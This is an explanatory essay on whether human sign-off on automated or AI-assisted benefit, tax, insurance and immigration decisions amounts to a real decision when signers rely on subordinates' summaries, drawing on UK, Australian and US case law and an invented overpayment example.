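# Whether human review of AI-assisted decisions is meaningful when reviewers rely on subordinate reports

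## How an automated finding reaches the person who signs

In human review of an automated decision, a person approves, changes or rejects the software's output before it takes legal effect. Benefit agencies, regulators and insurers use software to score, match and flag people, and many promise that a person makes the final decision. Lawyers often call this a "human-in-the-loop" system. Counsel, a magazine for barristers, uses the phrase for any algorithmic process that makes decisions with some human input.

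The person who signs a decision may never have opened the case file. Often they have read a page or two written by a colleague or by software, and approved the course it recommends. How meaningful that approval is depends on what happened before the page reached them.

### A benefit overpayment, from flag to signature

In an invented example, Ms Reed works shifts in a bakery and receives a monthly benefit that falls by 50p for every £1 she earns. The benefit agency's software compares her declared earnings with her employer's payroll records, finds £2,000 that she did not declare, and flags an overpayment of £1,000. That flag is an automated finding, which here means any score, flag, match, calculation or recommendation that software produces about a person.

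A caseworker, Mr Shah, picks up the flag. He is the preparer, the person who examines the finding and writes the report that the decision will be based on. His two-page report sets out the history of the claim, the sum, the rule that applies and a recommendation to recover the money from future payments. It goes to a manager, Ms Cole, who is the signer because her approval gives the decision its legal effect. She reads the report and approves recovery.

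Suppose the employer sent in one month's payroll record twice, so £1,200 of the £2,000 is a duplicate of a wage Ms Reed had already declared. Her undeclared earnings were £800, and she owes £400. The payslips that prove this have been in the case file since she uploaded them months ago. The mistake is harder to spot because the finding is partly right. She was overpaid, but by a smaller amount.

Whether anyone notices depends on how the agency has arranged the work. Mr Shah may check the finding against the file. He compares the payroll entries with the payslips and sees two identical entries for the same month. His report then recommends recovering £400 and explains why he departed from the software's figure. Ms Cole can see from the report what he compared and what he concluded. Unless he attaches the payslips, she is still relying on his account, but she can check it by asking which payslips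 he used or having them sent up.

On a busier day Mr Shah may pass the finding on without checking it. He copies £1,000 into the template, adds the claim history and the rule, and sends the report to Ms Cole. She sees two pages with a colleague's name at the foot and has no way of knowing that everything in them about the sum came from the software. If Mr Shah had checked a different, correct finding and agreed with it, his report could have read almost word for word the same, unless the form required him to list what he had looked at.

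In 2016, Arkansas cut Tammy Dobbs's home care from eight hours a day to five. Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, told the news outlet Context in 2025 that the only explanation she received was that a nurse's computer had made the decision, "not the nurse, no human being". By her account, the nurse was present but had no part in setting the hours. This is one claimant's account, but it shows why the presence of a professional between the software and the person affected is by itself weak evidence that a person made the decision.

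The agency may also have software draft the two-page report from the case record. Either Mr Shah glances over the draft or it goes straight to Ms Cole. She sees fluent paragraphs with a sum, a rule and reasons. If the program worked only from the flag, the draft repeats the £1,000 unchecked. If it also processed the payslips, the draft might point out the duplicate month, or it might wrongly describe the payslips as consistent with the payroll. Ms Cole cannot tell from the text which of these happened, and if Mr Shah never saw the draft, she has no colleague to telephone. She would then have to open the underlying records herself, if she has access and time.

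### Three questions about one signature

Suppose Ms Reed complains that no human decided her case, and the agency replies that a manager signed the decision. That reply could answer three different questions, which people often confuse.

One question is whether the decision is lawfully Ms Cole's. That depends on whom the legislation empowers to decide, what it requires that person to consider, and how far they may rely on others' work. Ms Cole might be the lawful decision-maker even if she read only two pages. Data protection law adds a test, meaningful human involvement, which separates a human decision from a solely automated one. The £600 mistake may give Ms Reed grounds to challenge the sum, but it does not by itself show that someone else made the decision.

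Another, practical question is whether the signer catches errors. That depends on whether the signer has the information, time and inclination to disagree, not on legal authority. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated finding despite available evidence against it, is one reason to doubt that signers catch errors. A simpler reason is that the signer may not have the evidence. If Mr Shah passes the finding on, Ms Cole won't find the duplicate payroll record however carefully she reads his two pages, because it isn't in them.

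The signature may determine who is responsible for explaining the £1,000 when Ms Reed appeals. It can do so even if Ms Cole was rubber-stamping, or approving a proposed decision without forming a judgment on it. An agency might reasonably want a named official on every decision for this purpose alone, but it would then be odd to offer the same name as proof that the figures are right.

The answers can differ. Mr Shah could find the duplicate and correct the sum, but the decision could still be unlawful because the legislation reserves it for an officer who never saw it. Ms Cole could also sign with full authority and be accountable for the result afterwards, even though nobody had checked anything.

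### The British assurance that staff always decide

A trial at the UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) shows how such a promise looks in practice. The DWP pays Universal Credit, Britain's main means-tested benefit for people of working age. Since 2022 it has run Targeted Case Review, which exists to identify and address incorrect claims, according to the department's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025). The Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains to claimants and advisers that a claim may be incorrect because the claimant is getting too much or too little, or because there is fraud. The National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, put the programme's workforce at around 6,000, some of them outsourced, in *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*.

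Software already helped choose which claims these staff look at. The Child Poverty Action Group's *DWP's Targeted Case Review* describes a DWP unit that used automation and data matching to send cases to the programme. In 2026 the department disclosed that it was also testing a machine learning model to help select them. Its permanent secretary, Dame Sarah Healey, said the model would help officials prioritise cases, with human judgement staying at the centre. A spokesperson said decisions on the selected cases "will always be made by a DWP member of staff". International Business Times UK reports both statements in *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*.

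The Department for Work and Pensions had earlier given the same assurance about a model that assesses requests for advances, the payments that new claimants can ask for before their first regular one. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* recorded the department's promise that a caseworker manually reviews cases and that there is no automated decision-making. The department's *Universal Credit Advances Model* describes the model as a supervised classifier, a program that learns from past cases with known labels to sort new ones. The model gives each request a risk score, and staff review the requests that score above a threshold. The department launched it in 2021, and it was still in use when Trendall wrote *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (2026).

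In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, asked how many claims AI or machine learning models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, and what proportion officials had upheld. The minister, Lilian Greenwood, replied in writing on 22 October 2026 that the Department for Work and Pensions does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". This is consistent with the trial, because reviews of Universal Credit claims are not fraud investigations, according to the department's *DWP blocks £1 billion in incorrect payments*. A model that picks claims for review therefore falls outside the denial. Because the answer says "directly", it also does not rule out staff referring a claim that a model has flagged. Greenwood gave none of the figures Spencer had asked for. The proportion upheld would have been the most useful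 here, since it would have given some idea of how often staff disagree with a model.

The spokesperson's promise concerns who decides the outcome once a review is under way. The department uses the model earlier, to choose whom to review, and that choice affects claimants before anyone signs a decision. Claimants get 14 days to produce evidence, often documents that are years old, and risk losing the benefit if they fail, according to *Inwazyjne kontrole osób na zasiłkach i emerytów. Nowe uprawnienia DWP*, a Polish Express news report on research by the Administrative Fairness Lab at York Law School. The department says some of the model's selection criteria will stay confidential to protect the benefit system. The promise also doesn't specify whether the deciding official will see the claimant's documents or a colleague's summary of them.

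Press coverage of the trial has repeatedly cited the same research lab's finding that only 21% of reviews find payment errors. The lab studied the programme for two years with the Welfare Benefits Unit, and their report, *Millions Reviewed*, came out in September 2026. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) gives a very similar official figure. It reports that 20% of reviewed claims were incorrect in 2024-25, below what the department had expected. CPAG notes that the department's early planning had assumed about 30%. Polish Express puts the number of reviews at more than a million a year. At a rate of 21%, roughly 800,000 of them would find no payment error.

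The 21% mainly measures how well the department picks claims, not how well reviewers check them. The other 79% is not an override rate, which is the share of automated findings or recommendations that human reviewers change. Selection only marks a claim as worth checking, so a reviewer can clear it without overruling the software. The figure does suggest that reviewers don't treat selection as proof, since they clear about four claims in five. It doesn't show how many errors they miss or how often they find one that isn't there, and it doesn't separate out the claims that the new model selected.

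The National Audit Office reported that the DWP had found the advances model around three times more effective than a random control sample at identifying fraud risk, and had concluded that it was reasonable to keep using it. The department's fairness analysis, published in July 2025, also showed that the model over-referred claimants aged 45 and above and non-UK nationals, who were then more likely to have to find extra evidence. A careful signer could not fix this problem, because claimants have to find the evidence even if staff then decide every case correctly. *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026) is the first empirical study of Targeted Case Reviews and includes interviews with 22 claimants who had been through one. The interviews are evidence of claimants' experience, but they cannot show how carefully officials read the files.

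Some findings now start outside the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). Under powers that Parliament granted in 2025, the DWP has begun to require banks to check accounts that receive benefits against certain eligibility rules, and to flag those that suggest undeclared savings or too long a stay abroad. The DWP states in *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive*, "A flag does not indicate fraud or wrongdoing." This is correct, and it makes the preparer's job more important, because a flag is a reason to make enquiries, which somebody must do before there is anything to sign.

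### Food-stamp errors in the United States

American states are adopting similar tools under a different pressure, the threat of financial penalties. They run the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, or food stamps, and the Trump administration's stricter rules penalize states that make too many payment errors. Marketplace, drawing on work by the CalMatters journalist Rebecca Plevin for Proof News, reported that states are now spending millions of dollars on AI systems to scan applications for possible mistakes before benefits go out. It called the systems untested.

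Scanning before payment is attractive because an agency that catches an overpayment in advance never has to recover it from someone like Ms Reed. But if a caseworker passes on a wrong flag unchecked, a household could wait for food assistance, or go without it, while somebody corrects the mistake. Such failures might affect many people. Context reported that the campaign group TechTonic Justice attributes 170,000 people's wrongful loss of food assistance in Rhode Island to an AI system the state introduced in 2016.

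## When the law requires the decision-maker's own satisfaction

Whether the decision to recover £1,000 from Ms Reed is lawfully Ms Cole's depends on the statute that authorises it. Many statutes allow someone to act only once they hold a particular view, using phrases such as "if satisfied that" or "where it appears to". Sometimes the law requires the decision-maker to form that view personally. If it required this of Ms Cole, she could not substitute Mr Shah's conclusion for her own.

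### Delegation and the Carltona principle

Most public powers are less demanding. Suppose the statute gave the power to recover overpayments to a minister, who has never heard of Ms Reed. The minister might delegate it to Ms Cole, who would then hold the power and exercise it herself. One condition that public law attaches to delegation is that the minister must keep close enough control for the decision to remain identifiable as the minister's.

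Ms Cole might also decide the case without any delegation. Under the Carltona principle, an official's decision can count in law as the minister's own. Illingworth explains in *Medieval institutions* that the conditions on delegation then don't apply, because the minister is acting through the official. The principle takes its name from a 1943 case about the wartime requisition of a factory. The regulations gave the power to the Commissioners of Works, but an assistant secretary in the ministry made the decision. The Court of Appeal rejected the argument that a commissioner should have made it personally. Lord Greene said that ministers had too many functions to attend to each one themselves, and that public business would halt if they had to.

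The Carltona principle still requires somebody to consider the case. If the minister may recover an overpayment when it "appears" to the minister that one exists, Ms Cole can form that view and the law treats it as the minister's. A personal power requires the minister to form it. The two kinds of power can be hard to tell apart because statutes may use the same words for both. In *Golden Chemicals* (1976), a minister could ask a court to wind up a company if it appeared to him that this was in the public interest. The judge accepted that an official, the Inspector of Companies, could form that view for him. Decades later, a court reached the opposite result on almost the same phrase.

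### How a court decides that a power is personal

The later case was the UK Supreme Court's *R v Adams (Northern Ireland)* (2020). In July 1973 a Minister of State, a rank below the Secretary of State, signed an order to detain Gerry Adams, later the leader of the Irish republican party Sinn Féin, without trial. Adams tried to escape twice and was convicted of both attempts in 1975. The government could make such an order "where it appears to the Secretary of State" that a person was suspected of involvement in terrorism. There was no evidence that William Whitelaw, then the Secretary of State, had ever considered Adams's case.

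In 1974, a lawyer advising the Attorney General warned that a court would probably require the Secretary of State to have considered the matter personally. Adams learned of this opinion in 2009, after it became public under the rule that opens official papers after 30 years. Without that rule, the issue might never have come up. The Supreme Court held that the order was invalid and quashed his convictions, because he could not escape from lawful custody if his custody was not lawful.

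Lord Kerr, who gave the judgment, relied first on the wording of the legislation. One paragraph gave the Secretary of State the power to make the order. Another allowed the Secretary of State, a Minister of State or an Under Secretary to sign it, and called it an order "of the Secretary of State". If a junior minister could make the order as well as sign it, Lord Kerr saw no reason for the drafters to have treated the two acts separately. The junior minister who signed Adams's order was therefore entitled to sign it, but the order was invalid because the Secretary of State had not made the decision himself. An agency that answers a complaint by producing a signature may have the same problem if its statute separates signing from deciding.

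The seriousness of the power also mattered, because it allowed detention without trial, possibly indefinitely. Lord Kerr took seriousness as a clue to what Parliament had intended. He thought the judge in *Golden Chemicals* was wrong to treat it as irrelevant to who must make a decision.

Workload was another clue to whether a minister had to decide personally. In an earlier case, *Doody*, the courts had let junior ministers set the minimum terms that life prisoners must serve. The Home Secretary had 274 mandatory life cases to consider in 1990 alone, and the statute did not reserve the task to him. Internment orders were more manageable, and Merlyn Rees, who became Secretary of State for Northern Ireland in March 1974, considered every one himself.

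On this approach, Ms Reed's complaint that the minister never saw her file would probably fail. Having to repay £1,000 is serious for her, but much less serious than indefinite detention, and no minister could personally decide overpayments for a whole country. The more cases an agency handles, the harder it is to argue that Parliament meant one named person to decide them all. Automated systems tend to produce many findings, so a court would often accept an official's decision as the minister's for the same reason.

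*Adams* left some uncertainty about whether a court should start by presuming that officials can act for a minister. Landmark Chambers' *The Gerry Adams judgment* describes what may have been a general understanding in government that they could, unless the statute clearly required the minister's own consideration. Lord Kerr's provisional view was that no such presumption exists, and that a court should just examine the legislation and the importance of the subject. He did not need to decide the point, because he thought the wording was clear enough to displace any presumption. *The Supreme Court's misunderstanding in the Gerry Adams case* (2020), from the think tank Policy Exchange, criticises the ruling and points out that the judgment never identifies the Minister of State who signed.

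### Officials who screen out requests

Australia's Migration Act is more explicit about who must decide. When a tribunal upholds a visa refusal, the immigration minister may substitute a more favourable decision if the minister "thinks that it is in the public interest to do so". Only "the Minister personally" may exercise this power, and the minister has no duty to consider any request. In *Davis v Minister for Immigration, Citizenship, Migrant Services and Multicultural Affairs* (2023), the High Court of Australia considered how much officials could do before a request reached the minister.

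Martin Davis, a British citizen, had arrived in Australia in 1997 and stayed in the mistaken belief that he had permanent residency. The other applicant, whom the court called DCM20, was a Fijian citizen who had lived there since the early 1990s. Both asked the minister to intervene. Under instructions from 2016, officials were to pass on a request only if they judged that the case had "unique or exceptional circumstances", and to close the rest themselves. An assistant director in the department applied that test and closed both requests, which "never reached the Minister's desk", according to the legal blog Administrative Law Matters.

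The leading judgment, by three of the judges, held that Parliament had allowed only the minister to decide whether helping an applicant was in the public interest. An official therefore could not decide that helping Davis was against the public interest, even though the minister could have ignored both applicants.

Officials could still do a good deal of sorting. The three judges accepted that Parliament ordinarily expects a department to separate "the wheat from the chaff" before requests reach a minister. The minister could also announce in advance that he would not consider requests that failed some objective criterion, and leave officials to apply it. The 2016 test was a problem because its examples of exceptional circumstances included serious hardship to an Australian family and exceptional economic benefit to the country. An official who weighed these was in effect assessing the public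 interest, and the instructions made that assessment final.

The judges made a finer distinction about an older set of instructions on repeat requests. The same problem might well have arisen if officials decided for themselves whether a case was exceptional and closed it on that basis, but not if they asked only whether there was a basis on which the minister *might* think it exceptional. Under the second approach, officials can still discard hopeless requests, but they send doubtful ones to the minister, who has the power to decide.

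According to the Australian Government Solicitor (2023), three more judges agreed with the result in separate opinions, making a majority of six out of seven. The court declared that the officials' decisions had exceeded the government's executive power. It did not grant either applicant a visa, and the minister remained free to refuse their requests or leave them unread.

*Davis* was about human screeners, but its reasoning seems to apply to software too. A program that rejected requests for lacking a required document would apply an objective criterion. If it instead scored each applicant's hardship and closed the low-scoring requests, its role would be much closer to the assistant director's. The minister might then give careful personal attention to every request that reached them and still fail to exercise the power as the law required, because the program had closed other requests before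 anyone wrote a report on them.

### A supervisor's signature on a tax penalty

American tax law also uses the word "personally", but with a different effect. Under section 6751(b) of the Internal Revenue Code, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) cannot impose many types of penalty unless the immediate supervisor of the employee who first determined the penalty has "personally approved" it in writing. Congress added the rule in 1998 out of concern that agents might threaten unjustified penalties to push taxpayers into settling.

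In *Davis* the minister had to make the judgment, whereas here the employee makes it and the supervisor approves it. This leaves open what approval involves. The US Tax Court addressed that question in *Computer Sciences Corporation v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2025), which concerned a penalty of about $45.6 million.

Computer Sciences, an information technology company, claimed a capital loss of $651.2 million. In March 2017 Steven Herrera, the agent examining its return, proposed to disallow the loss and add a 20% penalty. He sent the draft to his supervisor, Richard Guastello, who signed it the same day. Guastello approved the penalty on three more documents over the next two months. The company accepted that he had done so in time, but argued that he had not conducted a meaningful review, because he had not considered one of its possible defences.

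That defence is available to a taxpayer who has disclosed the relevant facts and has a reasonable basis for the tax treatment it claimed. One of the documents Guastello signed was a worksheet Herrera had filled in. One question on it was whether the company had attached either of two disclosure forms to its return. The company had used a third form, so Herrera correctly answered no and, following the instructions, skipped the next question, which was whether the company had a reasonable basis. The worksheet Guastello signed therefore contained nothing about the merits of the defence.

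The Tax Court found that Guastello's signature was enough. Judge Albert Lauber wrote that the statute does not call for an inquiry into the time or effort a supervisor spends on the task. The court had previously dismissed as "immaterial and wholly irrelevant" any questions about how thoroughly a supervisor had considered a penalty. Guastello had also met the company's own dictionary definition of "approve", which was to give formal or official sanction. According to the opinion, no court has ever held that the section requires a particular level of substantive review.

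Courts do require the supervisor to approve the penalty while he or she still has discretion to refuse, since approval would be an empty act once the penalty can no longer be undone. The Tax Court therefore requires approval to be meaningful in this one respect, but it does not require the IRS to show that the supervisor considered refusing.

The case is not a clear example of rubber-stamping. Guastello met the company's representatives in April 2017, and his handwritten notes recorded their argument that they had flagged the issues. He approved the penalty again two weeks later. The court held that, even if the law had required reasoned decision-making, the examination file showed it. The company could still raise its defence at trial, where the Tax Court would decide for itself whether the penalty was due. This makes the quality of the earlier approval matter less, at least to a taxpayer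 who can afford to go to court.

The government's own rules require no more than the court does. In the IRS's *Rules for Supervisory Approval of Penalties* (2024), personal approval means any writing that the supervisor intends as assent, with no signature or particular wording required. In one example, a supervisor's signature on a cover memorandum sending the case to the appeals office counts as approval of the penalty mentioned in the memorandum. Some commenters on the draft wanted electronic approvals to carry a digital signature and a timestamp. The IRS replied that this might be good practice but that the statute did not require it.

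The House of Representatives has since passed the US Congress' *Fair and Accountable IRS Reviews Act* (2025), which would rewrite the section. The bill would require approval before the IRS sends any written communication about the penalty. *Courts and Congress say IRS must approve civil tax penalties in writing*, by the law firm White & Case, says the bill would define the immediate supervisor and set an explicit deadline. These changes concern who approves and when, and would not make a supervisor read more.

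### Penalties that no employee proposed

Section 6751(b) exempts any penalty "automatically calculated through electronic means". The US Tax Court interpreted this exemption in *Craig S. Walquist et ux. v. Commissioner* (2019), another opinion by Judge Lauber.

Craig and Maria Walquist left $1,215 of unemployment benefit off their 2014 tax return and claimed a deduction of $87,648 that does not exist in tax law. An IRS program matched the return against other records, calculated that they owed $13,832 and added a 20% penalty of $2,766. It sent them a letter in July 2017. They did not reply, and in August the program issued a formal notice of the tax and penalty. No human examiner reviewed the penalty before the notice went out.

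The court held that the penalty needed no supervisor's approval because the program had applied a formula taken from the statute. Under that formula, an individual faces the penalty if the understatement of tax is more than $5,000 or 10% of the correct tax, whichever is greater. The holding also fit the purpose of the approval rule, which was to keep agents from using penalties as bargaining chips, since an agent could hardly bargain with a penalty that no person had reviewed.

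Nobody seriously argued the other side. The Walquists had no lawyer, refused to help prepare the case and did not attend the trial. They demanded that the court garnish the Treasury Secretary's wages, and the court fined them $12,500 for frivolous arguments. The Tax Court has nonetheless treated the ruling as precedent. Tax Notes' *No Approval Required for Automatically Calculated Penalty* reproduces a later decision that applied it to a different penalty, after another taxpayer failed to answer an IRS letter.

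Under the 2024 rules, a penalty stops being automatic and loses the exemption if the taxpayer challenges it, or the tax behind it, and an employee considers the response. A supervisor must then approve the penalty. Asking for more time and then sending nothing else does not count as a challenge, so the program can finish the case without an employee.

One commenter on the draft rules worried that the IRS could keep the exemption by ignoring a taxpayer's letter. The IRS answered that its policy was to consider such evidence fully, and that the rules did not cover how it handled correspondence. It added that if no employee had looked at the case, there would be no employee whose supervisor could approve the penalty.

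That is a fair reading of the statute, but it has the odd result that a penalty needs a second person's approval when a trained agent has considered it and no approval when nobody has. A commentary in Tax Notes warned that this could harm many poor taxpayers, because the IRS designed the software to process returns that claim a tax credit for people on low and middle incomes. Those who don't understand the letter, or never open it, are the least likely to send the reply that would bring in a human examiner.

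### Arizona's rule for insurance denials

Arizona's *House Bill 2175* (2025), which took effect after 30 June 2026, goes further. Before a health insurer denies a claim on the basis of medical necessity, its medical director must individually review the denial. The same applies to a direct denial of prior authorization, the approval a doctor seeks before giving a treatment. During each review, the director must exercise "independent medical judgment" and "may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source".

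This comes much closer to requiring personal satisfaction than the tax rule does. An IRS supervisor can comply by assenting to an agent's penalty with little or no thought, but a medical director who assents to each recommendation without thinking about the patient has not exercised independent medical judgment, even if the director signed the form. A court that followed the Tax Court's reasoning on the word "approve" would still have to interpret these extra words.

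Because of the word "solely", the director may rely on a nurse's or a program's recommendation as long as something else also supports the decision. The Act does not specify what else is needed, so it could be the patient's records, a call to the treating doctor, or perhaps the director's general knowledge of the condition, applied to a summary that someone else wrote. The director also reviews "the denial", which suggests that a person or program has already proposed one. Approvals need no such review, so the rule guards only against wrongful denials.

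The enacted text does not mention artificial intelligence. An earlier version that passed through the Arizona Legislature would have banned its use to deny any claim that involved medical judgment. That version would also have required a health care provider to review "each claim" and made it unprofessional conduct to deny one without that review. None of these provisions remained when the governor signed the bill in May 2025. According to a Senate summary, amendments narrowed the reviewers to medical directors.

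The trade press still presented the law as a limit on AI. Becker's *Arizona passes bill requiring independent review of prior auth, claims denials* gave recommendations from AI tools as an example of what a medical director could not solely rely on. The phrase "any other source" is broad enough to support that reading. But the final text lets an insurer use software to recommend every denial, provided that a medical director then reviews each one properly, whereas the ban would have kept software out of denials altogether.

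### How much the person has to read

Even the strictest of these rules can leave the decision-maker with very little to read. Before the 2016 instructions that failed in *Davis*, Australian officials worked under 2009 instructions that required them to bring every first request to the minister. They wrote a full submission for any case they thought was exceptional. They listed each of the others in a schedule, with a short summary of the issues, so that the minister could indicate whether to consider it.

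The three judges in the High Court of Australia said that the problem with the 2016 instructions did not arise under the 2009 ones. Officials had made much the same assessment under both, but in 2009 it determined how much the minister would read about a person, while in 2016 it determined whether the minister would read anything. The 2009 instructions left the minister in charge of the decision, even though an unpromising case might get only a brief entry in a list.

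If a statute required Ms Cole's personal satisfaction, it would similarly be unlawful for Mr Shah to decide the overpayment and merely tell her the result. She would have to reach her own view that Ms Reed owed the money, but she would not necessarily have to open the payslips. If she could lawfully form her view from his two pages, she might be honestly satisfied and still have the sum wrong.

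## When a decision-maker may rely on a summary written by others

Australian courts have considered in some detail whether someone in Ms Cole's position may satisfy herself by reading a two-page summary, though their cases concern ministers rather than managers. The High Court of Australia held in *Minister for Immigration, Citizenship and Multicultural Affairs v McQueen* (2024) that a minister who decides a case personally may usually read only a summary, provided it is accurate and gives a full account of what is essential. That condition is hard to apply because someone who has read only the summary cannot tell what it leaves out.

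### A missing fact and 400 unread representations

In *McQueen v Minister for Immigration, Citizenship, Migrant Services and Multicultural Affairs* (2022), Justice Colvin of the Federal Court of Australia, who heard the case first, reviewed the older law. Much of it goes back to *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend* (1986). In that case, an Aboriginal Land Commissioner had held an inquiry and recommended a grant of land, and the minister had to decide whether to support it. Later material showed that the position had changed since the report, but the department did not draw it to the minister's attention. The minister's lawyers argued that he could leave his staff to decide how much weight a fact deserved, and that there was no evidence they had failed to consider this material. The High Court rejected the argument. It held that unless the minister formally delegated the power,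 he had to exercise it himself, and that meant taking the new material into account.

Chief Justice Gibbs said that nobody could expect a minister to read all the relevant papers, and that a minister could reasonably rely on officials to summarise the facts. The summary could leave out insignificant facts, but if it left out a material fact that the minister had to consider, he would not have formed his satisfaction lawfully. Justice Brennan added that in such a case the minister's "ignorance of the facts does not protect the decision". The High Court has since cited an English appeal judgment, *National Association of Health Stores* (2005), alongside Gibbs on this point. A minister who relies on officials therefore still bears the legal risk of their mistakes.

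These passages became the standard authority for relying on summaries, although the court didn't need them to decide the case. As Justice Colvin pointed out, nobody in *Peko-Wallsend* claimed that a departmental briefing had told the minister about the new material. Because the material never reached him, the court didn't have to decide how much he could learn at second hand.

*Tickner v Chapman* (1995) raised that second issue directly. A heritage statute allowed the minister to protect an Aboriginal site after he considered a report on it "and any representations attached to the report". The complete report, by Professor Cheryl Saunders, reached his Canberra office with more than 400 representations on a Friday morning in July 1994. The minister was in Sydney, where he signed a declaration protecting the site late the next morning. He had read the report, and his staff had faxed him two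 of the attached documents. He relied on an adviser for the rest. She told him that the report reflected what people had written, although she had not read all of the representations herself.

The Federal Court held that the minister had not considered the representations. Justice Burchett reasoned that the statute used one verb, "considered", for both the report and the representations, so it had to mean the same thing for each. Staff could help the minister find out what the documents said, but he could not simply adopt someone else's assessment of their worth. Burchett cited *Jeffs v New Zealand Dairy Production and Marketing Board* (1967) for comparison. Chief Justice Black accepted that staff could sort the representations, group identical ones and summarise technical papers, but thought the minister needed to read some of the others himself.

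The third judge, Justice Kiefel, made two remarks that are hard to reconcile. She said "a mere summary" was not enough, because the minister would then be considering someone else's view of the representations. Two pages later she said he did not have to read each representation, provided his staff gave him a full account of its contents. Lawyers on both sides of a later dispute could therefore find support in *Tickner*.

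One document in that case also shows why requiring a decision-maker to read everything personally can be a problem. Ngarrindjeri women had supplied evidence in a sealed envelope marked with a warning that men should not read it. A female staff member read it and told the minister that it supported what Saunders had written. If the law had required him to read everything himself, he could have complied only by ignoring the women's warning.

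### The brief on Joseph McQueen

*To Cut a Long Story Short* (McClure and Theodorakakos, 2025) describes the case of Joseph McQueen, a United States citizen and former marine who had been in Australia for 22 years. In 2019 a court sent him to prison for drug offences, and his sentence was long enough that the law required the government to cancel his visa. The immigration minister could reverse the cancellation if satisfied that there was "another reason" to do so. McQueen asked for this in writing nine days after losing the visa. The minister's office requested a brief on the case more than a year later. By then McQueen had finished his sentence and spent six months in immigration detention.

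The department prepared a 13-page submission summarising what McQueen and his supporters had said, and 15 pages of draft reasons for refusing him. It attached the documents themselves (213 pages by the High Court's count, about 230 by the Federal Court's). They included McQueen's handwritten request, letters from his partner and children, medical information, and a decision by the Prisoners Review Board of Western Australia to release him on parole.

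The minister at the time, Alex Hawke, received the binder at Parliament House in Canberra at about 10 am on 13 April 2021 and made his decision at home in Sydney at around 4.20 pm the next day. The first page of the submission listed five recommendations, each with options to circle. Hawke circled "noted" for the history of the case and "consider personally" rather than sending it to a departmental delegate. He also circled "not revoke", "signed" for the draft reasons, and "noted" for a warning that McQueen would stay in detention until his removal from Australia. Stickers marked where to sign. He changed nothing in the draft. To prove the decision in court, the government produced a photograph, whose existence it never explained, of the open binder on somebody's lap beneath the steering wheel of a car.

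If a delegate had refused McQueen, he could have appealed to a tribunal, which would have looked at the merits again. The "consider personally" circle removed that option, because the law gives no such appeal against a minister's personal decision. Boughey (2024), in *Departmental advice in ministerial decision-making*, explains the usual justification, that ministers personally take decisions of high political content and answer to parliament for them. She did not think McQueen's case looked especially sensitive.

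Hawke signed reasons stating that he had considered McQueen's representations and supporting documents. Justice Colvin found that he had read only the submission and the draft reasons, and the High Court of Australia later declined to accept the signed statement as accurate. But Colvin also rejected the claim that Hawke had merely rubber-stamped the department's work, finding that he had read the draft reasons and satisfied himself that they matched his own. The legal question was therefore the narrow one of whether Hawke could make his judgment from a summary.

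### Why two courts required him to read the letters

Justice Colvin set the decision aside in March 2022. He accepted that officials could summarise facts for a minister if they did so completely and accurately. But he thought a summary of a person's representations was usually not enough, because it tends to lose their detail and nuance. Colvin had read the whole file and thought a minister could not properly consider it in less than an hour.

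The ruling changed official advice within about two weeks. *Legal alert* (2022), from the Crown Solicitor's Office, told officials in New South Wales to write briefs that would lead the decision-maker to consider the attached material personally. It advised that in most cases a minister would have to read everything the affected person had supplied.

In December, three judges sitting as the Full Court upheld the ruling in the Federal Court of Australia's *Minister for Immigration, Citizenship and Multicultural Affairs v McQueen* (2022). The government had already cancelled McQueen's visa without hearing from him, and he was in detention and facing removal. His letters were his one chance to change the minister's mind, and the odds were against him. He had no tribunal appeal in which to add to the letters or explain them later. The judges called his attempt "an exercise in persuasion" and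 concluded that the minister had to read the letters directly, because otherwise they could persuade only the official who summarised them.

The Full Court compared the summary with the file to show what had been lost. McQueen had written a 14-page letter to the parole board, recounting his experiences in chronological order. The department divided its contents among headings from Direction 79, a ministerial policy that did not bind a minister who was deciding personally. His partner, Mary Nunez, had pleaded for him many times over several years, but the summary grouped her letters together, so a reader would miss the repetition. Two of his children had written by hand to the judge who would sentence him, and the summary did not capture how they expressed themselves. It also mentioned the parole board's decision among points taken from other papers. The judges thought the decision would have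 carried more weight with someone who read the document itself, on the board's letterhead.

The Full Court did not require Hawke to read every word, and he could give less attention to representations that were repetitive or irrelevant. But he had to look at the documents themselves, not just a summary of them. The judges thought that, if he had delegated the case, it would be irrational to suppose Parliament meant the delegate to have junior staff summarise the letters and then decide without looking at them. Hawke had taken on the same task himself, had no deadline, and could have delegated it.

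That comparison is less decisive than it looks, because it shows only that the minister and the delegate have the same duty. A court that let ministers rely on summaries could let delegates do so too. The Full Court's account of persuasion is the stronger part of its reasoning, and it would apply to whoever made the decision.

### Why the High Court disagreed

All seven judges of the High Court of Australia allowed the government's appeal in April 2024, so the refusal stood. In a joint judgment, five of them agreed that the minister had to consider McQueen's representations, but found nothing in the statute about how the information had to reach him. The decision was serious, it could not be appealed to a tribunal, and the minister could have delegated it, but the judges thought none of this affected how a minister could become satisfied.

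The five judges also doubted that the Full Court's rule could work, because it required the minister to look at the documents, though not at every word, without saying how closely. The Full Court had criticised the summary for failing to convey the "full sense and content" of the letters, but the judges saw no legal error in this, because the same is true of any summary. They accepted that handwriting or repeated pleas might give a reader a different impression, but treated these as elaboration, outside the essential content. They held that Hawke had acted lawfully in reading the summary "and nothing more".

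McQueen also failed to identify anything false in the submission or any particular representation that the officials had left out. According to the joint judgment, even an omission would not necessarily have made the decision unlawful.

Justices Jagot and Beech-Jones agreed with the result in a separate judgment that gives a clearer test. They asked whether the minister had brought to mind the facts that give "shape and substance" to the representations, a phrase from *Peko-Wallsend*. The challenger has to identify something missing that was so important that the minister could not have considered the representations at all without it. Differences in wording, emphasis or emotional impact are not enough, even in combination. The Carltona principle did not help either side, because Hawke made the decision himself and the officials only prepared material for it.

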